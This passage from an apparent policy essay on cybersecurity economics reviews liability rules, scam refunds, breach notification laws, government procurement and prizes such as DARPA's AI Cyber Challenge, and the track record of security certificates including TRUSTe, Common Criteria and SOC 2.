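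The liability shift also moved some losses away from the parties that could have prevented them. Banks and networks decide whether a purchase needs a PIN, but by 2021 merchants on the signature networks were losing 7.9 cents to fraud per $100 of purchases, while banks were losing 4.3 cents. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) had expected merchants' losses to fall as more merchants installed terminals.

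*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that online fraud on the signature networks rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, and then by less than 2 cents in the two years after the liability shift. Many other countries saw online fraud jump after they adopted chips, and the usual account, repeated in American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* (2019), is that chips pushed fraud online. In the United States, fraud in shops may have remained too easy for criminals to bother moving online, and firms already had fairly good tools against online fraud.

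### Refunds for tricked bank customers

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The Payment Systems Regulator's (PSR's) rule splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks, up to £85,000 per claim. Most refunds are due within five business days. Banks may deduct up to £100, and may refuse to refund careless customers who were not vulnerable.

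Before the rule, banks that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses, and most other banks refunded far less. Receiving banks generally paid nothing, even though they had provided the accounts the criminals used. The rule raised the receiving bank's cost on a £1,000 scam from zero to £500.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, estimates that the value of these scams was £73 million, or 21 percent, lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. Refunds rose from 54 to 65 percent of losses, but because losses fell, the total amount banks refunded hardly changed.

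No bank was exempt, so there is no comparison group. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the banks with the most to lose from it improved most. The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 percent. Some of this would have happened anyway, since banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year. But the banks' own accounts also suggest that the rule mattered. One that had not signed the code described the rule as "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection models, payment holds and monitoring of incoming money. The rule also seems to have strengthened the commercial case for anti-fraud technology, increasing demand for a defense already on the market.

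The rule cost banks an estimated £44–56 million a year in prevention, claims handling and paperwork, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Criminals also adapted. Losses to scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and late-reported scams fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because scams would have grown without the rule.

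Banks rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, according to the PSR (2026), which is some evidence against the common objection that refunds make customers careless. That figure may understate carelessness, because some banks told the evaluators that the exception for lack of care is hard to use. Only 24 percent of customers knew about the rule in January 2025, and the rest could not have become careless because of it.

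Some people the evaluators interviewed argued that the rule leaves out the online platforms and phone companies where many scams start. The PSR plans to publish data on the platforms by the end of this year.

### Breach notification laws

The PSR had also begun publishing each large bank's scam figures in 2023. Banks used them to compare themselves with rivals, but few considered them a main reason to invest, and customers did not noticeably leave the worst performers. American breach notification laws also rely on information, requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. The laws don't make companies pay for the harm, but companies do have to pay for the letters and face bad publicity, and customers who know about a theft can freeze their credit or sue.

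States passed data breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

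Later studies found that breach notification laws had less effect. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) used data from 2005 to 2017 and found only a slight reduction in identity theft. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler) found no reduction in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term.

Comparing states probably understates the effect of breach notification laws, because companies operate across state lines. When criminals obtained records from the data broker ChoicePoint, the company first notified about 35,000 Californians in 2005, as California law required. After a public outcry, it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere, most of whose states had no such law yet. Even so, requiring firms only to tell people about a loss seems to have done much less than requiring them to pay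 for it.

### The European product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software companies pay for some of the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless. It covers products first put on the market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text covered only products launched "after 9 December," which would have left those launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this.

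A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can take cybersecurity flaws into account, and they presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add such rules. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts also consider whether it failed to do so, which could matter for security software that misses an intruder.

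Several provisions apply directly to break-ins:

- A manufacturer stays fully liable even if a criminal exploited the flaw.
- It can't escape by showing that the product was safe when sold if it could have supplied a security update and did not.
- Its liability can fall, or disappear, if the customer carelessly failed to install an update.
- A contract can't cap what it owes the injured person, whereas American software licenses typically set such a cap.

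A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. AI tools that find flaws cheaply will probably make this harder to prove.

Volunteers who write free software outside a business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for the flaws in it. This gives companies a reason to check shared code, but not a strong enough one. In the earlier example, ten firms shared a free library, and the largest paid for one week of checking at $5,000. Suppose the firms' customers also lose as much from flaws as the firms do. If the firms had to pay for both losses, the largest would buy a second week, but four weeks would be best for everyone.

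The main limit is that only individuals can claim, or those who take over their rights, such as an insurer that has already paid them, so the invented firm with the $2 million loss would get nothing. Individuals can recover losses from death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. They can also recover losses from damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or to data that they don't use for work at all. A family whose photos disappear because of a flaw in its home storage device could recover the cost of restoring them. If the intruder only copied the photos, the family would need to claim under a privacy law instead.

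The directive also takes effect unevenly, because each of the 27 member countries must write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Victims in countries that miss the deadline generally can't use the directive itself to sue a company. The European Commission's first evaluation is due in December 2030.

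### Would the conditions hold for AI attackers?

Every card purchase and bank transfer passes through known companies, so fraud victims always knew who should pay. Victims of a break-in by an autonomous AI attacker often won't know. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by holding liable a party that victims can always find, such as the vendor of the flawed software. When criminals used hijacked computers to flood websites with traffic, Varian proposed holding liable the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, who could press their users to install protection. Companies that rent out computing power could be held liable for attacks by AI agents in the same way, but attackers could then rent it in another country or use stolen accounts.

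Losses are also harder to prove. A bank customer can show a payment of exactly £1,000, but much of the invented firm's $2 million would be lost sales and staff time, and a vendor would dispute both. Fixed payments are one solution. California lets people whose data is stolen because of a company's poor security claim at least about $100 each without proving a loss. At $100 each, a breach the size of Equifax's would cost $14.8 billion, far more than most companies could pay.

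Many of the weaknesses that AI attackers have used have known remedies, such as login requirements and patches, and liability could speed up their adoption. Against an attacker who finds a new flaw in a well-run system, there may be no affordable remedy, and a vendor forced to pay would raise its prices. Remedies can also stop working. The card networks' rule specified which equipment merchants should install, and criminals got around it by damaging the chips. The British rule is suited to attackers who adapt quickly because it made banks pay regardless of how the fraudster had tricked the customer, so they had to keep changing their defenses.

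Many software companies could not pay the damages if they were held liable. For example, a hypothetical vendor could spend $50,000 a year to cut the annual chance of a $10 million loss to its customers from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it would prevent an average of $100,000 in losses a year. But a vendor with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it only $10,000 a year, and the vendor would skip it. Insurance could help, but one flaw can hit every customer at once, and Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could buy coverage if the law made vendors pay for software risks.

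### The case against strict liability for software

Strict liability would probably burden small producers most. Anderson and Moore cite research by Ghose and Rajan, who found that the costs of complying with three American laws on accounting, banking and health data fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms, partly because the big accounting firms applied one approach to everyone. The rules could also reduce competition. If small software makers closed or sold out to large ones, more customers would depend on the same code, which would make each flaw more valuable to attackers. The European directive lets a manufacturer that uses a small software maker's code agree not to pass on the cost of a claim, but victims can still sue the small firm directly.

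Liability can also lead companies to spend money on lawyers instead of security. Reed Smith advises companies to do five things before the directive takes effect: map their legal exposure in each country, prepare to disclose evidence, review contracts, audit their handling of cybersecurity and updates, and reassess their insurance. Only the audit is likely to make a product safer. A law firm naturally recommends legal work, but the directive does give companies reasons to buy it. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and in many EU countries advice from in-house lawyers isn't confidential, so some companies may write down less about their security problems. Under the British rule, part of the banks' £44–56 million similarly went on handling claims, disputes and reporting.

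Courts are also slow compared with how quickly AI attackers are improving. Ten months after CrowdStrike's faulty update, a judge had decided only which of Delta's claims could proceed. Under the directive, someone harmed in 2027 has three years to sue, and appeals could delay the first important rulings past 2030. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every eight months, it will grow 64-fold in four years. Rulings on what security the public was entitled to expect in 2027 will therefore come too late to be of much use to software designers.

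Firms don't wait for rulings, which weakens this objection. Merchants had about four years' notice of the chip card liability shift, and the number of scam payments in Britain began to fall before the refund rule took effect. But in those cases, and under the American limits on customers' losses, firms knew in advance roughly what they would owe and did not have to guess what a court would consider defective.

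A rule for software could work the same way. For example, vendors could owe a fixed sum to any customer, including a business, that suffers a break-in through a flaw reported to the vendor more than 60 days earlier and still not fixed. Customers would not have to prove carelessness or the size of their loss, and vendors could avoid paying by fixing reported flaws in time. The rule would do nothing about flaws that attackers find first, and customers would still need to work out how the intruder got in, which small firms often can't do. Vendors would also face a flood of AI-written reports, some of them wrong, each starting a 60-day clock.

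## Government purchasing and prizes

Fining vendors for unfixed flaws would require a new law, but a government can use its own spending to change what firms supply. It can refuse to buy anything that fails a security standard, or it can pay for a defense that no private buyer would order.

Refusing to buy software that fails a security standard works best on large vendors, which usually ship the same product to everyone. Suppose a vendor sells $100 million of software a year, 5 percent of it to the US government, and keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Failing the standard would cost it $4 million a year, so it would make the required improvements if they cost less than that, and its private customers would get them too. A vendor with $2 million in sales and the same federal share and margin would lose only $80,000 a year and might stop selling to the government instead.

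The federal share of worldwide security spending is probably close to 5 percent. The White House asked for about $13 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity in fiscal 2025, which is about 5 percent of Gartner's figure for worldwide security spending this year. Adding the Pentagon's budget would raise the share, but both budgets also pay for staff.

### Software attestations

In 2020, Russian spies got into federal agencies through a software update from SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on software security. In September 2022 the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to use software only from producers that had signed a form attesting to practices such as building software in secured environments and checking it for known vulnerabilities. OMB did not approve the form until March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software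 Security Requirements*, and agencies had until that September to collect it for all the software the rule covered.

The requirement lasted 16 more months. Biden had also ordered officials to write the attestations into federal procurement rules, but the Trump administration withdrew that order in June 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry saw this as a sign of further rollbacks. OMB canceled the requirement itself on January 23, 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes." OMB also objected that the policy ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks. Agencies may still ask for the form, so Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*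 (2026) predicts more uncertainty for vendors, who could now face different demands from different agencies.

OMB was right that the attestations were unproven. They described a company's practices, and nobody showed that those practices led to fewer flaws in its software. OMB's claim that the attestations were "burdensome" is more doubtful. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writes that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the standard behind the form. He heads SAFECode, an industry association for software security, whose members probably found the form easier to sign than a small company would. Still, a form that careful firms can sign easily and careless firms can't sign honestly is useful to a buyer who can't judge quality. However, if most important vendors could already sign the form, it would have led few of them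 to change.

### The Pentagon's contractor certification

The Pentagon has gone further and tried to verify its contractors' claims about their security. Since 2016 it has required companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information to meet 110 security requirements, and in 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet them. The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the program that followed in 2020, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. Those with sensitive defense information need an inspection by an accredited outside firm every three years, and government inspectors examine the most critical cases.

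Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers, objected to the cost of CMMC. The Pentagon simplified the program in 2021, finished the rule in October 2024 and began putting self-assessments into contracts on November 10, 2025. Outside inspections were due to start a year later, but the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, suspended them on July 13, 2026, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, but most now only assess themselves. Contracting officers are also removing outside inspections from existing contracts, and officials would not rule out canceling CMMC, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

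The case for the suspension rested mainly on cost. The Pentagon had estimated assessment costs at $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. SBA (2026), from the US Small Business Administration, counted all the costs of compliance and estimated about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside inspection and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. By those figures, about two-thirds of the cost remains after the suspension. Much of that presumably pays for security measures that contractors should have had since 2016. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarizes an investigation by Federal News Network, reports that contractors who wrote to the Pentagon often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of inspections.

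The shortage of inspectors is a stronger argument. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* counts 92 approved inspection firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, while SBA estimated that more than 120,000 small businesses would have to comply. If all of them needed an inspection every three years, each firm would have to do about 435 a year, though the real number would have been lower because many businesses could have assessed themselves. But GAO had found in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage.

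Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also objects to the design. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She wants continuous checks that keep pace with attackers using advanced AI models, and she pointed out that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a factory floor. A three-year certificate does seem slow against AI attackers, because the length of hacking task that AI can finish has been doubling in well under a year. For now, though, the suspension mostly replaces periodic inspections with contractors' own assurances, not with continuous checks.

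Contractors' own assessments of their cybersecurity can be badly wrong. In 2021, the defense contractor MORSE Corp gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told MORSE in 2022 that its score was −142, but the company did not correct the record for almost a year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

A whistleblower had sued MORSE under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. People who report such fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, as he did. This suits a market where buyers can't see quality, because it pays people who can to report fraud. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled a similar case for $875,000. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* stresses that a company is liable for the false statement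 even if nobody breaks into its systems.

A company that could save $388,600 (SBA's figure) by lying would have to see more than about an 8 percent chance of getting caught before a $4.6 million settlement would deter it. Most liars probably face a much lower risk. Pacific CMMC Intelligence's *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a consultant's newsletter, puts all cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act at $52 million in the last fiscal year. That averages $260 for each Pentagon supplier, or $2,600 for each liar if one in ten lies. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, expect the pause to raise the legal risk because the government will look harder at contractors' statements about themselves. Closer scrutiny would help only if it also caught more of the false statements.

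By October, the Pentagon's reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options include clearer labels for sensitive information, credit for work done under other standards, and a narrower restart of outside inspections. Officials have not approved any of them.

### Deadlines for known exploited flaws

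The US government also gives its own agencies deadlines for installing patches. In November 2021, CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* set up a public catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Agencies generally had two weeks to fix a newly discovered flaw after CISA listed it, and six months to fix an older one. Attackers had used less than 4 percent of known flaws, according to Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), so CISA chose to have agencies concentrate on a short list.

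| Who and what | Time to fix |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies, critical flaws, 2020 | 15 days |
| Federal agencies, high-severity flaws, 2020 | 30 days |
| Organizations that Bitsight scanned, flaws in the catalog, median | 174 days |
| The same organizations, other flaws, median | About 600 days |

The 2020 figures come from Nextgov's *CISA Data Shows Federal Civilian Agencies Faster Than Industry at Patching* (2020), which reported that private operators of critical infrastructure took longer to patch. So agencies were patching faster even before the 2021 directive, but they already had deadlines. For internet-facing systems, a 2019 directive had given them 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 to fix high-severity ones. The measured times match those limits exactly, which suggests that agencies were working to the deadline.

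The other two figures come from Bitsight, which rates companies' security by scanning their systems from outside, and were reported in The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster*. Organizations fixed cataloged flaws about 3.5 times as fast as other flaws, although most of them had no duty to follow the catalog. The catalog doesn't explain the whole difference, since flaws that attackers are using tend to get more publicity anyway. The two studies also measured different flaws in different ways, so the table can't show precisely how much faster the government is.

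CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed cataloged flaws an average of nine days faster than others, and 36 days faster on systems that face the internet. CISA's directive made agencies report their progress but did not punish missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Private firms have no such duty to report, and their performance seems to be getting worse. Tenable, which sells tools for tracking flaws, cites Verizon data in *CISA BOD 26-04 FAQ vulnerability remediation impact* showing that organizations completely fixed 38 percent of cataloged flaws in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025.

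In June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with one that ranks flaws by risk. According to ExecutiveGov, how urgent a flaw is depends on whether the system faces the public, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attacker would gain. AI agents will probably make attacks on many more flaws fully automatic, so more flaws should count as urgent. CISA cited AI's effects on the number of flaws and the time left to fix them, and urged organizations outside government to adopt similar rules, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

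FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by December 7. Providers that run the same systems for private customers will patch them faster for everyone, but those that keep a separate service for the government may not.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered prizes for AI systems that could find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. It awarded $2 million to each of the seven finalists (DARPA 2024). The three winners shared another $8.5 million in August 2025, including $4 million for first place. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge scoring* puts the total prize money at more than $29 million. AI companies also gave the teams free use of their models.

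DARPA planted flaws in real programs so that it could check the answers:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The percentages come from DARPA's *AIxCC results*. In the final, the teams together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, reports in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* that the teams also wrote 11 patches for real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the number of planted flaws as 70 instead of 63, which lowers the final percentages to 77 and 61. It also shows that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs and none for C programs.

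DARPA's advertised cost of about $152 per task is not directly comparable to the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, because several tasks can involve the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing, which, at $152 per task, works out to roughly 2,360 successful tasks, many of them presumably different teams' answers to the same problem. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws gives about $5,000 each. A single team working alone would have spent less per flaw, since it would not have repeated others' work. The total also leaves out the cost of building the systems and the time maintainers spend checking the results.

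The teams agreed to release their systems for free. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that four came out immediately and the other three would follow within weeks. DARPA then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software and worked with its maintainers. By the time this effort ended in March 2026, they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which works out to at most $17,000 in prizes per flaw. A summary of OpenSSF's *AIxCC challenge impact on open source security* reports that one tool, FuzzingBrain, had found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group, had formed a team to look after the systems.

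People use the tools, but the evidence is mostly about the teams that built them, and it is much less clear whether maintainers run the tools on their own code. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, finds that the teams made technical advances and identifies limitations that remain unsolved.

Within a year of DARPA's contest, AI companies were finding thousands of flaws without a prize, so DARPA may have paid for something the market was about to supply. But the contest also rewarded patches, and the backlog is now in repairing flaws. The reward for a patch depended on the contest's tests, however, and curl's maintainers spend much of their time on what comes after a patch is written, such as reviewing it and adapting it to older versions.

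### Advance purchase commitments

A prize rewards a demonstration, so the winner gets paid even if nobody uses the invention. In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises, before a product exists, to buy a set quantity at a set price if the product meets a specification, so the maker earns money only by delivering it.

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among children in poor countries. Deliveries began in 2010, and more than 150 million children had received the vaccine within about a decade. The vaccines were nearly ready when the promise was made, so the money probably did more to build factories than to produce inventions.

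A hypothetical company could build an AI agent that defends small water utilities. Development would cost $40 million. Each utility would pay $3,000 a year and cost $2,000 a year to serve. With 10,000 utilities over three years, the company would earn $30 million before development costs, so it wouldn't build the agent. If each utility's protection is worth another $5,000 a year to its residents, the project would create a net benefit of $140 million. A government that promised to add $500 a year per utility would raise the company's earnings to $45 million before development costs. The promise would cost taxpayers $15 million if the agent worked and nothing if nobody built it.

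The hard part would be writing the specification. A vaccine's target changes slowly, whereas AISI's hardest simulated network fell to new models within months. A contract that named today's attacker would pay for an obsolete defense. The buyer would therefore need to specify:

- the attacker, for instance the strongest model on sale on the day of the test, with a fixed computing budget
- the share of attacks that may succeed, on networks the vendor has not seen before
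- a limit on false alarms that suits a utility with no security staff
- payment in yearly installments for each utility where the agent still passes a new test

Those terms would put the risk of faster attackers on the vendor, so it would ask for a higher price. The buyer could share that risk by paying a smaller amount if a stronger model beats the agent but the agent still stops last year's attacker.

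The US government has made this kind of promise before. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines that almost no private customer would order, for protection against biological and other unconventional weapons. Two years later the government canceled a small company's contract, worth about $877 million, when the company fell behind on an anthrax vaccine. Paying only on delivery protected taxpayers but deterred companies that could not carry the risk, and Congress then allowed payments for progress before delivery.

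No government seems to have made such a commitment for defenses against AI attackers. In the open letter they signed in August, OpenAI and other companies asked governments to pay for the defense of essential services, but they named no product, quantity or price. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a proposal to spend about $100 million on using AI to rewrite widely used open-source code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory flaws. This would be closer to a grant, because it would pay for the work whether or not anyone adopted the new code.

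### Which measures last

A change of president ended the software attestations, but CMMC's history is less partisan. The first Trump administration started it, the Biden administration simplified it, and the second Trump administration put it into contracts and suspended the next phase eight months later. The patching deadlines survived the change of president, and CISA has since updated them. The costs of meeting those deadlines fall mostly on agencies, which can't lobby against them the way contractors can. Prizes are the hardest of these measures to undo, because the winners have been paid and anyone can keep a copy of the released tools.

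An advance purchase commitment needs the most protection against the government backing out, since a company might spend years on a product before it gets paid. The vaccine donors signed binding agreements, and the World Bank guaranteed the money. An American version would probably need Congress to set the money aside at the start, as it did in 2004.

Reversing a rule also weakens the next one. Contractors that paid for an outside inspection before July gained little over competitors that waited. If the Pentagon sets a new date for inspections, more contractors will have reason to wait and see whether it keeps that date.

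## Certificates, labels and legal minimum standards

Private buyers also struggle to judge other companies' security, and many rely on certificates. A certificate is an outsider's assurance that a product or company meets a standard. If buyers can trust it, sellers of good products can charge what those products are worth.

In the earlier lemons example, the good product was worth $100,000 and cost $70,000 to supply, and the bad one was worth $20,000 and cost $10,000. Suppose a laboratory starts testing products for a fee that comes to $10,000 per customer. Buyers who trust its seal will pay up to $100,000 for a product that carries it, so the good seller returns to the market and earns $20,000 per customer. But the seal would also raise a bad seller's profit from $10,000 to $90,000 per customer, before the fee. The bad seller therefore gains on average by paying for the test if its product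 has more than a one in eight chance of passing.

Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* states that a certificate signals quality only if good vendors can get it at lower cost than bad ones. This condition often fails for two reasons. Bad firms have the most to gain from a seal, so they may seek it most, which economists call adverse selection. Firms also usually pay their own evaluators, who lose business by failing customers.

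### The TRUSTe seal

In the late 1990s TRUSTe began selling a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with sites that did not, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's programs automatically visited websites, gave each one a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed its downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

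His comparison covered about half a million popular sites, and included a rival seal run by the Better Business Bureau (BBB):

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to have the TRUSTe seal, so visitors who saw it should have trusted the site less. A tester who gave one certified site an email address received 485 messages a week.

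TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy policies and did not limit junk mail or bundled software, so SiteAdvisor was testing for things TRUSTe had not promised to prevent. Visitors probably didn't know the rules were this narrow. Complex sites could also fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones, but the result held when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the others had to make changes before they received it. This defense is weak because if every rejected applicant was untrustworthy, then about 17 percent of all applicants were, nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal. If TRUSTe screened well, adverse selection was even stronger than the table suggests.

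TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year, so it had little reason to remove them. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. This share is lower than the one in the table because it includes less popular sites. Edelman attributes the increase to honest early members giving the seal a reputation that worse sites could then buy. He judged past members by their later behavior, so the trend is less certain than the comparison for 2006.

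BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its sites were untrustworthy, a result that would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the program to new applicants, while the laxer seal stayed on the market.

### Common Criteria

Under an American scheme from the 1980s, government engineers evaluated secure computer systems themselves. These evaluations often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. The scheme's successor, an international scheme called Common Criteria, lets vendors hire commercial laboratories for all but the most demanding evaluations. National authorities license the laboratories to try to keep them honest.

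A vendor can still choose the most lenient laboratory. Around 2009, Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its license, even after researchers found flaws in products it had evaluated. Disciplining a laboratory would cast doubt on the licensing authority's own scheme. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany thought that French proposals for devices recording truck drivers' hours were insecure. The French had an English laboratory evaluate their requirements, and the British government dropped its objection because challenging the evaluation would have undermined confidence in its own laboratories.

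Vendors can also influence what the laboratory tests. One evaluation of Windows NT covered only computers without disks, which few customers would have wanted. An IBM security device earned the highest rating under a similar American scheme, but the rating covered only its hardware, and Anderson and his colleagues broke in through the software.

Card terminals in British shops are a worse case. Their specification required that tampering with one cost a criminal at least $25,000, and the banks' trade association described them as "Common Criteria Evaluated." Researchers, including Anderson, found that they could easily compromise the two most common models. The British agency in charge of the scheme disclaimed responsibility because the terminals had been evaluated but not certified. The trade association kept the evaluation results and the laboratory's name secret.

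Vendors disliked the scheme too. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the executive who ran product certification at the security company Symantec said, "We're just going through the motions." These are critics' examples, and nobody has compared how often evaluated and unevaluated products are broken into, the way Edelman compared websites. Governments have since changed the scheme, and in 2014 they agreed to rely more on shared test requirements for each type of product.

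Certificates seem to work better when the people who would bear the loss control them. Underwriters' Laboratories began testing fire doors and extinguishers for insurers in 1894 and became one of the best-known safety testers. Anderson and Fuloria expected similar results in industrial control systems, because plant owners pay for accidents and know their equipment. Shell, for example, agreed to promote one company's security certificate through its purchasing requirements.

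An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

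### Audit reports that nobody checked

Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the company's security controls. The startup Delve sold AI software that promised to get companies through the process quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous critic alleged that Delve invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms signed without checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) repeats the allegation that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. Chio runs a company that helps customers assess their suppliers, so he stands to gain from the affair.

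Delve's founders deny the allegations, which they called a "coordinated smear campaign," according to The Tech (2026), an MIT newspaper. Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*, reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain some of the similarities, since reports on the same controls should look alike.

However, reputation does have some force once a failure becomes public. Customers relied on reports from substandard audit firms in Delve's network until an anonymous post raised the alarm. In April, Delve removed those firms and offered customers free new audits, and its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short," according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, an analysis of Delve's competitor Vanta, predicts that established companies will gain as Delve's customers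 redo their certifications.

Even financial auditors, who face regulators and lawsuits, can miss a great deal. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* reports that the accounting firm BDO approved the accounts of First Brands, an auto parts supplier, six months before the supplier collapsed. First Brands' transactions had hidden more than $10 billion of debt. BDO defends its audit and argues that fraud is hard to detect when managers conceal it. An intruder in a computer network also hides, and even the managers may not know it is there.

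### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, has the best record of any security certificate discussed here. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over who has access, defenses against malware, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire that a board member signs and an assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

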